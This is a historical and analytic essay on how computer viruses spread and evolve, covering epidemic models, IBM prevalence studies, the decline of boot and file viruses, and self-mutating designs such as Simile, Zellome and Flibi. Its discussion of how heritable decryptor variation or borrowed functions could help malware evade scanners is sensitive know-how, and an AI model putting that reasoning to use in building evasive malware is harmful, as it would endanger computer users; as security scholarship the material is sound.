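When the virus is rare, 1 − I is close to 1, so the infected fraction grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. The point where b equals d is the epidemic threshold. Above it, the virus spreads until new infections and removals balance. Setting the right side to zero gives the level at which this happens:

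I = 1 − d/b

Suppose users clean a tenth of the infected machines each day, so d is 0.1, and b is 0.5. When 1 per cent of machines are infected, about 0.5 per cent of all machines catch the virus in a day and users clean 0.1 per cent, so the virus spreads. When 80 per cent are infected, new infections and removals each come to 8 per cent of all machines a day, so the infected share stays at 80 per cent.

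In a simulation by White and colleagues of 100 machines with this five-to-one ratio, the number infected rose and then levelled off. In a second simulation, the birth rate was 10 per cent below the death rate, and the virus died out after a very small outbreak. In small populations, a virus above the threshold can also die out by chance before it infects many machines.

A scanner raises the death rate, but so does anything else that leads a user to clean a machine. Changes in hardware or habits can lower the birth rate. The model therefore shows how much removal it takes to eliminate a strain, but not what causes the removal.

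### Why so few machines were infected

Even the most common real viruses only ever infected a small percentage of the world's computers, far below 80 per cent. Well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs.

The model can produce such low levels only if a virus's birth rate is barely higher than its death rate. A virus levels off at about 1 per cent of machines if its birth rate is 1 per cent higher than its death rate, and at about 9 per cent if it is 10 per cent higher. If the birth rate is even slightly lower than the death rate, the virus dies out. Many unrelated viruses persisted at low levels, and they are unlikely to have all fallen within such a narrow range by chance.

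The model unrealistically assumes that every machine can infect every other. People exchanged software and diskettes with only a few others, mostly within the same group. If Alice shares with Bob and Bob with Carol, then Alice probably shares with Carol too. Once a virus enters such a group, most of its contacts are soon with machines that are already infected.

When the IBM group included local sharing in its simulations, viruses spread more slowly at first, and growth could be roughly linear instead of exponential. This matched the real data, in which a successful virus took months or years to become widespread. Sparse sharing also lowered the level at which infections settled, but Kephart and colleagues acknowledged that it did not lower it enough to explain the observed figures.

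Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) offered a further explanation for well-protected companies. When staff found an infected machine, they also checked the machines around it, which the researchers called a "kill signal". Because the virus spread through local sharing, the machines staff checked next were the ones most likely to be infected.

The physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed a different answer for malware in the wild in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). In a scale-free network, most machines have few connections but some have very many. These hubs catch a virus often and pass it to many others, so they can sustain an infection that would die out in a more even network. If a scale-free network is large enough, it has no epidemic threshold, which is the minimum rate of spread a virus needs to persist.

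Suppose a virus crosses each connection at 6.5 per cent of the rate at which users clean infected machines. In a network where every machine has six connections, this ratio must exceed one sixth, or about 17 per cent, for a virus to persist, so this one dies out. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's network, machines also have six connections on average, but each has at least three and a few have far more. Their approximate formula gives an infected fraction of 2e^(−1/(3 × 0.065)), or about 1.2 per cent. A virus can therefore persist at a low level even when its rates of spread and removal are not almost equal.

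However, their model connects machines at random apart from the hubs. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* showed that a threshold returns when a machine's neighbours are also strongly connected to one another, as they are on the internet. Software sharing among Alice, Bob and Carol has this structure too. Hubs may therefore explain less about diskette viruses than the original model suggests. Even so, low prevalence alone is not evidence of effective scanning, since the pattern of contacts can also keep a virus rare.

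### Diskettes, drives and Windows

The histories of individual viruses indicate more directly what made them rise or fall. White and colleagues traced four in detail, and each virus's success depended on how well it suited the computers of its time.

| Virus | How it spread | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Through the boot sectors of diskettes, but not of hard disks | Declined as PCs began to start from hard disks |
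| Stoned | From hard disks to diskettes in drive A only | Levelled off in 1991, then declined as 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones |
| Jerusalem | Through program files | Levelled off around the end of 1990, then almost disappeared as Windows spread |
| Form | From hard disks to diskettes in any drive | Became the most common virus and levelled off by the end of 1994 |

Brain became active only when someone started a computer from an infected diskette. Early PCs often had no hard disk, so people started them from diskettes every day. If the diskette was infected, Brain then infected other diskettes they inserted. People with hard disks usually started from a diskette only for special tasks such as maintenance, then restarted from the hard disk, which removed Brain from memory. Brain appeared only once in IBM's sample after 1990. The IBM group had no accurate counts from the years when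 Brain was common, so its account of the decline rests on anecdotes and informal figures.

Stoned could remain on a hard disk, but it copied itself only to diskettes in drive A. It had started on 5.25-inch diskettes, which do not fit a 3.5-inch drive. As manufacturers changed the size of drive A, Stoned could move between fewer machines. Form had neither limitation, and it became steadily more common through 1992 and 1993 while Stoned declined. Scanners could detect both, so detection does not explain why Form spread while Stoned declined.

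The Jerusalem virus infected files on any kind of disk, so changes in drives did not affect it, yet incidents fell from a steady level in 1991 to five in 1994 and one in the part of 1995 that the study covered. Other file viruses also declined. File and boot viruses caused about equal numbers of incidents in 1992, but by the second quarter of 1995 boot viruses caused nearly 90 per cent.

Experiments at IBM's laboratory suggested that the fragility of Windows was the cause. A typical file virus in memory often kept Windows from starting, so users had to clean or reinstall their machines before they could work again. Windows usually worked normally with a typical boot virus, so users had little reason to suspect an infection, and the virus went on infecting diskettes.

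Windows therefore had the same role as the weeders in Vavilov's account of crop mimicry. Although nobody had designed it to, it separated file viruses from boot viruses by failing to run when a file virus was present. Some users then removed the file viruses with antivirus software, but the failure of Windows determined which viruses they removed.

In 1994, the IBM group had used this explanation to predict that boot viruses would keep rising, including some that were still rare, and that file viruses would keep falling. By 1995, AntiEXE and AntiCMOS, two previously uncommon boot viruses that could spread from within Windows, were approaching the prevalence of Form. Anyone could have extrapolated the overall trend, which had begun in 1992, but the rise of rare boot viruses was a more specific test of the explanation.

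### What antivirus software changed

White and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold antivirus software, wrote that they would have liked to credit such software with the decline of file viruses. They rejected this explanation because the common viruses had been known for a long time and even older products detected them. If antivirus software had caused the decline, all the common viruses should have become rarer, but boot viruses were increasing.

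This argument shows that scanners did not cause the shift from file to boot viruses. They may still have removed many viruses, and without them there might have been far more infections of both kinds. But removal changes the proportions of different strains only if it affects some more than others. A scanner that finds every common strain equally well just makes them all rarer.

A media scare in 1992 led to a sudden burst of virus removal. The Michelangelo virus overwrote parts of the hard disk on infected computers started on 6 March. As that date approached, news reports predicted damage to hundreds of thousands of machines, and later to millions. People queued to buy antivirus software, and some shops sold out.

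In the two weeks before 6 March, incident reports in IBM's sample reached a record level because people were searching for viruses and found ones they would otherwise have found later or not at all. They found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports were lower for the next few months, then rose again. The search temporarily reduced viruses of all kinds, but it does not explain the lasting difference between boot and file viruses.

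Inside organisations, antivirus measures had a clear effect. Kephart and White compared the period when IBM's sample was introducing them with 1991, when they had been in place for some time:

| | During introduction | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of PCs infected per incident | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Incidents involving more than five PCs | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share of infected PCs in those large incidents | 59% | 19% |

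Very large incidents had always been rare in the sample, so Kephart and White inferred that the sample was below the epidemic threshold, meaning that no virus could sustain itself there and new incidents came from outside. Antivirus software was only part of the programme that reduced the size of incidents. The organisations also taught users about viruses, told them whom to contact and sent people to remove infections quickly. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these measures, and it has no control group of similar organisations that took none.

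Well-protected organisations could eliminate viruses from their own machines, but the viruses continued to circulate on less protected machines and repeatedly re-entered those organisations from there.

Data from the later 1990s also suggest that the use of antivirus software mattered more than its availability. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed Virus Bulletin's prevalence reports on 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many strains disappeared within two months. The number of remaining strains then fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses.

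About 42 per cent of strains with a characteristic lifetime of 14 months survive another year, compared with about 18 per cent of those with a lifetime of seven months. Yet antivirus companies usually had a remedy on the market within days or weeks of the first report. The two physicists concluded that a strain's persistence depended less on how soon a remedy existed than on whether people took precautions.

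### New systems and new kinds of malware

Boot viruses lost their advantage when users moved to Windows 95. According to Kephart and colleagues, most boot viruses could not spread under the new system, which also warned users about most changes to boot sectors. Windows 3.1 had exposed file viruses by accident, but the boot-sector warning was a form of protection, so from then on the computing environment included defences that did not come from antivirus companies.

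In September 1995, White and colleagues forecast how new operating systems and networks would affect viruses, but they did not anticipate macro viruses. In terms of the model, macro viruses had a higher birth rate than earlier viruses because people exchanged documents freely. They could also infect any computer that ran a suitable version of Microsoft Word, including Macintoshes, which DOS viruses could not infect.

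*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares such changes to the way one community of plants replaces another after a disturbance. Smith classified 8,530 malware families and major variants, mostly from the antivirus company Symantec's catalogue, by type and date of first detection from 1986 to 2013. Viruses dominated until about 1996, when macro viruses began to multiply. No type dominated between 1998 and 2002. Trojans, which rely on users to install or run them and do not copy themselves, later became dominant.

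Smith used a Hill number, a measure of diversity from ecology, to track how evenly new malware was spread across the four types. For proportions p₁ to p₄, it is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which equals 4 when all four types are equally common and 1 when there is only one type. The value rose sharply after 1998, peaked between 2000 and 2002, and then declined. For example, Symantec's detections in 2013 were 87 per cent trojans, 9 per cent viruses, 4 per cent worms and almost no macro viruses, which gives a value of about 1.6.

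Smith attributes the turnover to both the environment and antivirus software. Boot viruses declined with the floppy disk. Macro viruses were no longer a major source of new malware by 2006, after Microsoft Office began asking users before it ran macros and scanners became better at detecting them. Worms declined from 2007–08 as companies fixed the security holes that worms exploited and improved their antivirus products. In his view, some macro viruses and worms declined partly because their success prompted companies to close the weaknesses they relied on.

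This account gives scanners a larger role than the IBM study does, but Smith's data cannot show how large. Several defences improved at once, and he did not measure their separate effects. He also counted new families and variants instead of infections. He uses what people wrote as a proxy for what spread, reasoning that malware writers produce more of whatever succeeds.

### What authors wrote and what spread

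Nachenberg attributes the growing complexity of viruses partly to antivirus developers. He writes that as antivirus products became able to detect the latest viruses, virus writers invented new ways of hiding them. This claim is compatible with the IBM data if scanners mainly influenced what virus writers produced and the computing environment mainly influenced which viruses spread.

If this is right, new forms of concealment should have followed advances in detection, but the strains best at hiding need not have been the most common. Virus writers did respond to signature scanning with encryption and then with polymorphism, yet easily detected boot viruses led the prevalence tables, and the complex metamorphic viruses that Ször and Ferrie studied hardly spread among users.

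This division is only approximate, though. The environment also affected what people wrote. Word macro viruses became possible only once Word had macros, and Smith's counts show that authors moved from one type of malware to another as systems changed. Antivirus software also affected what spread inside protected organisations, and that influence probably grew once products could update themselves over the internet instead of relying on users to install new signatures.

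Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, measured how long removal took under these newer conditions. They used reports from Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, from April 2017 to April 2018. For each malicious file, they treated the day Defender first classified it as malware as the day a signature became available.

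If fewer than about 60 per cent of the susceptible computers were infected by then, removal was quick and took about the same time regardless of the number. Above that level it took about 3.2 times as long, and the time depended on the proportion infected. Antivirus software was therefore a substantial cause of removal on these machines, and an early signature made a considerable difference.

But the study did not test how well this works against malware that varies. The researchers identified each file by a hash, a kind of checksum, and concentrated on files that had appeared on at least 200 machines. A polymorphic virus would have looked like many different files, most of them too rare to include. Their model also assumed that strains did not change. The results show how quickly antivirus software can remove copies that stay the same, which is when variation would help a virus most.

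This makes it harder to apply the IBM conclusion to later malware. In the early 1990s, a boot virus could remain common for years even though scanners recognised it, because many computers had no scanner. On machines that receive new signatures automatically, an unchanging file has much less time to spread. Scanners on these machines could favour strains that vary, even if differences in hardware and software mattered more among DOS-era viruses.

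### Old malware still in circulation

A strain can still persist for many years after antivirus companies learn to detect it. Smith describes the worm Conficker, whose epidemic peaked in 2008, as relatively easy to detect, yet researchers found it extremely difficult to estimate how many computers it had infected. Antivirus companies receive data only from machines that run their products and send it back, and much malware probably remains on machines without up-to-date protection.

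Sality, a family of polymorphic file viruses first seen in 2003, was still active in 2026. Its operator controlled the infected computers as a botnet, a network of machines that follow someone else's commands without their owners' knowledge. On 31 August 2026, American and European authorities and several private organisations cut the operator off from the botnet. The news site CyberScoop reported that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices in 23 years. According to CyberInsider, more than 15,000 computers were still infected at the time of the operation, or roughly one for every 700 ever infected.

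Sality was polymorphic and lasted, but it is unclear how much polymorphism contributed. CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical part of the operation, gives two other reasons in its account, *Peer Pressure*. Infected machines passed commands directly to one another, so there was no central server whose loss would disable the network. The virus also attached itself to program files and spread through shared network folders, removable drives and file sharing. Variation may have helped it escape scanners, but the effect can't be measured because there is no comparable version of Sality without a polymorphic engine.

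The direct connections between machines protected the botnet against investigators, who try to separate all the copies from their operator at once rather than delete them from individual computers, as a scanner does. In this case, investigators manipulated the network so that infected machines lost contact with the operator's systems, and the US Department of Justice and its partners seized internet domains linked to Sality. Owners had typically been unaware of the infection, as users of Windows 3.1 often were with boot viruses, so they had little reason to remove it themselves.

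Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB drives, returned after law enforcement seized its infrastructure in 2019. *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 850,000 computers were cleaned. Seven years after the seizure, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported that the worm was distributing a new version of CoffeeLoader, another malicious program. A worm can return because a clean-up missed some copies, or because someone kept the code and released it again.

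## Can selection act on the variation that a mutation engine makes?

A mutation engine can give every copy of a virus a different decryptor, and some of those decryptors may escape a scanner. Selection can build on this only if the copies that escape pass on whatever let them escape. Most engines prevent that because they generate each new decryptor independently of the old one.

### Simulated mutation

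Nachenberg wrote that the polymorphic viruses of his time "do not mutate at all". In biology, a mutation is an undirected copying error. Most mutated offspring of a biological virus fail, but the virus survives because it produces so many. Random errors are riskier for a computer virus, since an error in its code will most likely crash the host program and alert the user. A mutation engine avoids this risk by choosing among decryptors that its author designed to work, and the virus copies the encrypted body underneath without changing it.

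Iliopoulos and colleagues called such differences cryptic variation, which changes how copies look but not what they do. They contrasted it with functional variation, in which copies do different things, such as using a newly found security hole. In their view, polymorphic and metamorphic engines produced only cryptic variation, and viruses that lacked functional variation could not differ in fitness, or reproductive success. They reasoned that a scanner that can recognise what a virus does catches every copy, however the copies look.

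This reasoning applies to scanners that check behaviour. A scanner that checks bytes can detect some copies and miss others, and selection can then act on the differences between them only if those differences are inherited.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the individuals that reproduce minus the average for the whole population. The response, R, is the change in the population average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the degree to which offspring resemble their parents in the trait more than they resemble the population at large, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

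Suppose the wheat in a field averages 100 centimetres tall and a farmer sows seed only from plants that average 110, so S is 10. If h² is 0.4, the next crop will average 104. If the tall plants were tall only because they grew in better soil, h² is 0 and the next crop will average 100 again, however strictly the farmer chooses.

The same calculation works for an invented virus whose engine can write 1,000 forms of decryptor, of which a scanner detects 900. Each copy scores 1 if it escapes the scanner and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 0.1 before scanning and 1 among survivors, so S is 0.9. In one version of the virus, each copy draws its form afresh from all 1,000, while in the other, a copy keeps its parent's form 99 per cent of the time and draws afresh otherwise.

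| | Fresh form every time | Parent's form kept 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that escape before any selection | 10% | 10% |
| Copies of an escaped parent that escape | 10% | 99.1% |
| Copies of a detected parent that would escape | 10% | 0.1% |
| Heritability | 0 | 0.99 |
| Response, R | 0 | 0.891 |
| Copies that escape in the next generation | 10% | 99.1% |

The 99.1 per cent is the 99 per cent of copies that keep the parent's form plus a tenth of the 1 per cent that draw again. Heritability is the difference between the second and third rows because each copy has a single parent.

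With fresh draws, the scanner removes nine tenths of every generation and the next generation is no better at escaping, so each survivor has to make ten copies on average for one to survive. In the other version, each survivor needs only slightly more than one copy, so the strain could persist even where it spreads slowly.

Undetected copies can accumulate without heredity. In an example from Ször and Ferrie, files were restored from backups and infected again. Missed copies stayed in place, while new copies replaced the detected ones. Each new copy had the same one-in-ten chance of being missed, so more copies persisted, but the strain did not get better at evading detection.

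Keeping a parent's form also has a disadvantage. If the second version of the virus spreads from one escaped copy, nearly all its descendants will have the same form. Once the antivirus company adds that form to its list, only about 0.1 per cent of their new copies will escape, compared with 9.9 per cent if the engine drew each copy's form afresh. A virus author who expects antivirus developers to collect samples and update their scanners therefore has good reason to prefer an engine that ignores the parent's form.

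Selection can still act on the engine. The engine is part of the virus's body, which is copied exactly, so a strain whose engine produces many forms that scanners miss passes that ability on. If two strains were otherwise alike, selection by scanners would favour the one with the better engine. But an ordinary engine rewrites only the decryptor, so differences between engines must have another source.

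### Viruses that changed slowly

Some real viruses kept the same form for a time. Whale, for example, changed form at only about half of its infections. If a scanner had known 27 of its 30 forms, about 55 per cent of the copies made by a parent the scanner missed would also have escaped, compared with 10 per cent if every copy had picked a new form at random. But a scanner could list all 30 forms, which would remove this advantage.

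Skulason, in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, described a group he called slow polymorphic viruses. All the copies such a virus makes on one machine appear to have the same decryptor, but copies made on another machine, or on another day of the week, have a different one. An analyst who infects some test files can therefore find the same decryptor in all of them and choose a signature that fails everywhere else.

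These copies resemble each other because they share an environment, like wheat plants grown in the same good soil. If the machine determines the decryptor, a form that escapes the scanner on one computer is lost when the virus reaches the next, and heritability between machines is close to zero. Heritability is higher if a copy inherits its parent's decryptor and changes it only occasionally. Szor and Hypponen (1998) reported that the Windows virus Marburg changed its decryptor very slowly, so a form that escaped the scanner would last for many copies if it travelled with the virus.

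The metamorphic virus Simile, which its author called MetaPHOR, had something closer to genes. According to *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007), the virus carried 24 probabilities that affected its choices when it made a copy, such as whether to encrypt the body, which encryption method to use and where in the host to put the code. When the virus made a choice, it usually adjusted the probability so that the new copy, which inherited the adjusted value, would be slightly more likely to choose the same way.

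In the algorithm that Beaucamps prints, each choice changes a probability by only about 0.4 percentage points on average (1/256), and no probability can go much below 3 per cent or above 97.

Suppose that a scanner catches every encrypted copy and misses every unencrypted one, and that the virus starts with even odds of encrypting. Every survivor then comes from a choice against encryption and has inherited a number one step further in that direction. After about 120 generations, the chance of encryption would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 3. Without a scanner, some lineages would drift towards encryption and others away from it, and the average would stay at 50. (The even odds are only for illustration. Beaucamps gives the real starting chance of encryption as 15 in 16 in one passage and 1 in 16 in another.)

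Beaucamps calls this a kind of natural selection, with viruses as the prey and antivirus programs as the predators. The design meets the conditions for selection, since the copies differ, inherit their differences and may survive at different rates. However, a single copy with a strong tendency would not prove that selection had occurred. Each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, so a lineage can drift to an extreme by chance. Copies from many unrelated computers would be better evidence if they had all shifted towards the choices that scanners detect less often.

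Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) reported in *Striking Similarities* that antivirus companies had received samples of Simile from several large corporations in Spain, which they took as a sign of a minor outbreak. The virus also appeared on a preliminary supplement to the WildList, a list of viruses found on users' computers. But neither they nor Beaucamps compared the numbers in those samples with the ones in the original, so nobody knows whether selection by scanners had changed them.

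### When appearance affects survival

Iliopoulos and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that copies cannot differ in fitness unless they differ in function. If a scanner recognises only some forms, copies with other forms survive better, even though all the copies do the same thing. Iliopoulos and colleagues themselves mention an accidentally altered variant of the CIH virus that escaped most scanners while copying itself as before. An ordinary mutation engine can therefore produce differences in fitness, but those differences are not heritable.

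Scanners have sometimes missed most forms of a virus. Skulason describes an antivirus company that obtained the polymorphic virus samples reviewers were going to use in a comparative test. Its developers apparently added search strings for those samples, and the product scored 100 per cent. Later examination showed that it detected only 5 per cent of the virus's copies. On a computer with this product, 19 copies in 20 would have survived because of their appearance alone.

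The gaps were usually much smaller. In Virus Bulletin's *Comparative Review*, Dr Solomon's scanner detected 99.5 per cent of the polymorphic samples, missing only some samples of two viruses, Cruncher and Smeg. F-Prot detected 94.6 per cent. But a missed sample can leave descendants only if it can spread. Skulason noted that one of the SMEG viruses occasionally produced corrupted copies that could not spread, and that a scanner that relied on the decryptor to reveal the virus would find nothing in them.

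The claim does hold for a scanner that can detect the code that stays the same between copies. Generic decryption works equally well against all the decryptors of an ordinary polymorphic virus, provided the emulator can run them. Simile varied far more, but Beaucamps pointed out that each time it ran, it compressed its code into a form that stayed roughly the same from one generation to the next. A scanner that searched memory for that form would catch both encrypted and unencrypted copies, and most of the 24 numbers would stop affecting survival.

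One of the 24 also controlled part of the virus's behaviour, the share of suitable files it infected. In Simile this share was initially half, and it could change from copy to copy. A copy that infects more files spreads faster, but it may also be easier to notice. Iliopoulos and colleagues stated that no malware changed its function between generations by design, and Simile is a small exception. But Simile's author had already programmed the whole range of possibilities. Ferrie (2011), in *Flibi night*, called this a kind of evolution that cannot produce new behaviour.

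### Why random changes break machine code

New behaviour would require changes to the working parts of a virus, and machine code tolerates very few. The x86 processors in most PCs read instructions of varying length with no marker between them. If an error turns a short instruction into a long one, the processor reads the start of the next instruction as part of it and may misread what follows. An instruction also depends on the values or addresses it uses, so an error can leave it valid but make it write to the wrong place in memory. When a change works only if the instruction and the address both change to match, the two errors it needs rarely occur together.

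Researchers describe this fragility with the neutral fraction, which Iliopoulos and colleagues treat as the share of mutants that can still reproduce. A stricter definition would count only those that reproduce as well as their parents. Ideally, they wrote, 10 to 40 per cent of mutations should be neutral for a population to evolve easily. Proteins in living things fall in that range, as do some computer languages designed for evolving programs. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the figure for x86 code at a fraction of 1 per cent.

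Neutral mutations matter because a useful new function may take several mutations, and the early ones often bring no benefit. A lineage has to survive those before it can reach the later ones. If a fifth of all mutations are neutral, a lineage survives five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, compared with about once in 320 billion if only 1 in 200 is neutral.

Iliopoulos and colleagues did not think time would be an obstacle. In a long experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one strain gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they estimated that a computer virus could go through that many generations in weeks. Doing so in three weeks would take about one generation a minute. A virus can copy itself that quickly on one machine, but then all the copies face the same scanner. The boot viruses in IBM's sample needed months or years to become widespread, so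 a generation that included a move to a new computer took much longer than a minute.

In 1994, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford reviewed computer viruses as a possible form of artificial life and found no functional evolution in them. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, he mentioned that someone might write a virus that evolved by itself but quickly dismissed the idea, because the task seemed too daunting and the program might have to be larger than the operating system it infected.

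### Zellome

W32/Zellome, a 2005 worm that arrived as an email attachment, used artificial evolution for a narrower purpose, to find its decryptor. Ferrie and Shannon analysed the worm in *It's Zell(d)ome the one you expect*. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the better of many candidate solutions, alters and combines them, and repeats the process.

Zellome encrypted each byte of the worm with a randomly chosen quadratic formula. To take an invented case, the formula might be 2x² + 3, which turns 5 into 53. The decryptor then has to turn 53 back into 5, for instance by subtracting 3, halving the result and taking the square root. School algebra provides such a formula at once, but Zellome searched for one as follows:

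1. It generated 16,384 random arithmetic expressions.
2. It scored each expression by how close its results came to the original bytes.
3. It built the next generation from the better ones. About 15 per cent were unchanged, 50 per cent were mutated and 35 per cent combined parts of two parents.
4. It stopped when an expression gave the right answer, to within 0.5, for all 256 possible bytes.

The search usually took 50 to 150 generations, or five minutes to half a day. Selection repeatedly found the same kind of solution without anyone specifying it. Every successful expression that Ferrie and Shannon saw contained a square root, as one would expect for the inverse of a quadratic.

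But the search selected expressions for decrypting correctly, and scanners played no part in that selection. Zellome also discarded the population after each search and began the next with new random expressions, so the next copy inherited nothing. Ferrie and Shannon found the results no harder to detect than those of an ordinary polymorphic engine.

The worm also had bugs. The program it wrote around the decryptor did not always compile, and two variants lacked a file that their compiler needed. On Windows XP, all but the latest variant crashed before sending any email. Ferrie and Shannon concluded that the bugs and the slow search kept Zellome from working as a practical worm. Its failure is weak evidence about whether malware can evolve, since even a bug-free version would have been a conventional polymorphic worm with an unusually slow engine.

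### Borrowing functions that already work

Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed a way around the fragility of machine code. They represent malware as a set of functions, {M₁, M₂, …, M_N}, and add an evolutionary function, EF, which occasionally takes a working function from the computer's own software and attaches it to the malware. After several generations, the set becomes {M₁, M₂, …, M_N, EF, N₁, …, N_m}, where N₁ to N_m are the borrowed functions.

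A random change to a byte usually breaks something. Adding a complete function that runs separately from the existing code is more likely to be neutral, because the malware can still copy itself even if the function does nothing useful. Very occasionally a borrowed function would help, perhaps by making the malware resemble a legitimate program or by running for so long that an emulator times out. Bacteria do something similar when they exchange small pieces of DNA called plasmids. A virus that borrowed functions would not need to contain a whole evolvable language, which answers Spafford's objection about size.

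They proposed such a program but did not build or test it. A function that works in one program also needs the right inputs to work in another. Sperl (2010), in *Taking the redpill*, noted that a Windows program must list in its file structure the system functions it uses and give each the correct number of inputs. A random insertion will rarely meet both requirements.

Scanners might also detect EF itself if it stays constant. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested hiding it with a metamorphic engine, but they accepted that evolving malware might share detectable features and that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

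### Sperl's evolving programs

Thomas Sperl designed a language that tolerates errors, an approach that Iliopoulos and colleagues had considered daunting. Earlier researchers had evolved self-copying programs inside simulated computers with specially designed instruction sets. Almost every error was fatal in CoreWorld, from 1990, but its successors Tierra and Avida worked much better. Tierra's programs found other parts of their code by matching patterns instead of using fixed addresses, and Avida's language also separated each operation from the values it acts on. Sperl wanted similar properties in programs that ran directly on an ordinary Windows PC.

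In his language, one byte stands for one instruction, and a small translator converts the bytes into x86 code when the program starts. There are 256 possible bytes but only 49 instructions, so several bytes can have the same meaning. The genetic code has the same kind of redundancy. Its 64 three-letter codons specify only 20 amino acids, so some mutations in DNA leave the protein unchanged. Because every instruction in his language has the same length, an error in one doesn't shift the boundaries of the next.

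Sperl wrote an ancestor program that copied itself within one folder and started its copies. Each program could make five copies, each with a 68 to 90 per cent chance of containing at least one changed bit. Separate guard programs closed copies that crashed, got stuck in endless loops or ran for too long. The experiment included no antivirus program, and Sperl described natural selection in it as weak because the copies competed only for processor time and disk space.

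He stopped the first long run after some hundred generations and found that all the files were identical. A mutation had altered the instruction that one program used to change bits in its copies, so its descendants no longer mutated. Their competitors kept producing broken offspring, so the lineage that copied itself perfectly took over the population.

This was clearly selection, and it favoured accurate copying. In terms of the breeder's equation, it raised heritability to its maximum and removed the source of new differences. Malware that mutates at random would be under the same pressure whenever most of its mutations are harmful, unless scanners remove unchanged copies fast enough to offset the losses from harmful mutations.

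Sperl then added a guard program that looked for clones and deleted them. It checked each running file with a probability of 1 in 59, so it had about a 51 per cent chance of finding a group of 42 clones in one round. The guard acted like a signature scanner targeting the most common form, and it kept the population changing.

After an estimated 400 to 600 further generations, Sperl compared 100 files with the ancestor. The files had an average of 192 mutations, and 153 mutations were present in every file, which suggests that all 100 had a fairly recent common ancestor. Many mutations were in unused parts of the file. Sperl analysed two in the active parts. One changed the bytes of an instruction without changing what it did. The other let programs also use three punctuation marks when naming their copies, whereas the ancestor used only the letters a to z. This functional change arose by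 accident and spread to the whole sample, although it probably made no difference to survival.

To measure robustness, Sperl compared how many mutations per byte had accumulated in active code and in padding, the filler bytes where a mutation does no harm. If active code had half as many as padding, about half of the mutations in active code must have been fatal. He obtained a robustness of 0.424 for his language, nearly four times the 0.115 he obtained for an older self-mutating program written directly in x86 code.

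The second figure is doubtful because Sperl divided by a padding density of 0.092, while his own count for padding is 0.062, which would give about 0.63. His figure for x86 code rests on only ten mutations and is far higher than the fraction of 1 per cent that Iliopoulos and colleagues gave. Both calculations favour the new language, but neither gives a precise neutral fraction. Sperl left open the most important question, whether his programs could develop new functions.

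### Flibi

In March 2011, Ferrie analysed W32/Flibi, a working virus built on Sperl's language. It copied itself to other drives, including removable and shared ones, and introduced random errors into the copies. Each byte had a 0.02 per cent chance of a changed bit, so a 6,000-byte file would have about one change per copy. The virus sometimes also swapped neighbouring pieces of code, and one time in five it deleted up to 32 bytes.

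Flibi could in principle acquire new behaviour. It found the Windows functions it needed by calculating short numbers from their names and comparing these with stored numbers. If a mutation changed a stored number, the virus might find a different function and do something its author had not planned.

Ferrie thought other outcomes more likely. Many mutations were fatal because they damaged the part of the file that tells Windows how to load it. He also expected repeated deletions to shrink the virus until it only copied itself to a single folder and waited for a user to run it again. Such a virus would still reproduce but hardly spread. And he expected good generic detection to wipe out Flibi before it could change beyond recognition.

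*Flibi* (Ferrie, 2011), published that November, describes a later version that added markers for where code begins and ends, and a form of horizontal gene transfer. In biology, this means that an organism acquires genes from one that is not its parent. The addition brought Flibi closer to the borrowing that Iliopoulos and colleagues had proposed. No outbreak of Flibi, or of any other virus built to evolve new functions through random changes, appears to have been documented since.

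## Have viruses and worms changed by accident and spread better for it?

Ordinary viruses have sometimes changed by accident, and many of these changes clearly passed to later copies. It is harder to show that the changes helped the viruses spread, because researchers rarely compared changed and unchanged copies on real computers.

### Damage in unimportant places

According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, a variant of CIH, a Windows virus also known as Chernobyl, escaped most scanners after random corruption altered code the virus did not need. The variant's descendants would have inherited the damage and kept the advantage, but Iliopoulos and colleagues give no figures for how far it spread.

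David Chess of IBM describes a similar accident in *Mushy Mutating Macros*. A bug in the Frodo virus occasionally corrupts a small part of the virus itself. The damage is in the payload, which rarely runs, so Frodo continues to spread. When the damaged payload does run, it freezes the computer instead of overwriting the start of the hard disk.

These viruses were lucky, since random changes usually break machine code. Macro viruses survived damage far more often.

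### Word's copying fault

A macro virus often consists of several macros. When a user opens an infected document, one of them copies the set into Word's global template, which Word loads whenever it starts. From there the virus copies itself into other documents. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, found that in Word 6.0 any read or write error during copying could corrupt the new macros without warning. A user could cause such an error by taking a diskette out of the drive too soon.

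Many of the damaged copies still worked, for several reasons that Bontchev gives in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so damage to a line that never ran had no effect. Many viruses also contained a command to ignore errors and continue with the next line that made sense. Virus writers often put the same copying code in several macros, so one macro could fail without stopping the virus. Bontchev suspected they did this out of laziness rather than foresight.

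The Npad virus had about 100 lines, roughly half of them payload that rarely ran. Chess counted more than 70 variants of Npad. By October 1999 Muttik put the number at about 200. He attributed all but the original to Word's copying fault, which he considered the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998. Iliopoulos and colleagues write that the fault produced thousands of macro virus variants in all.

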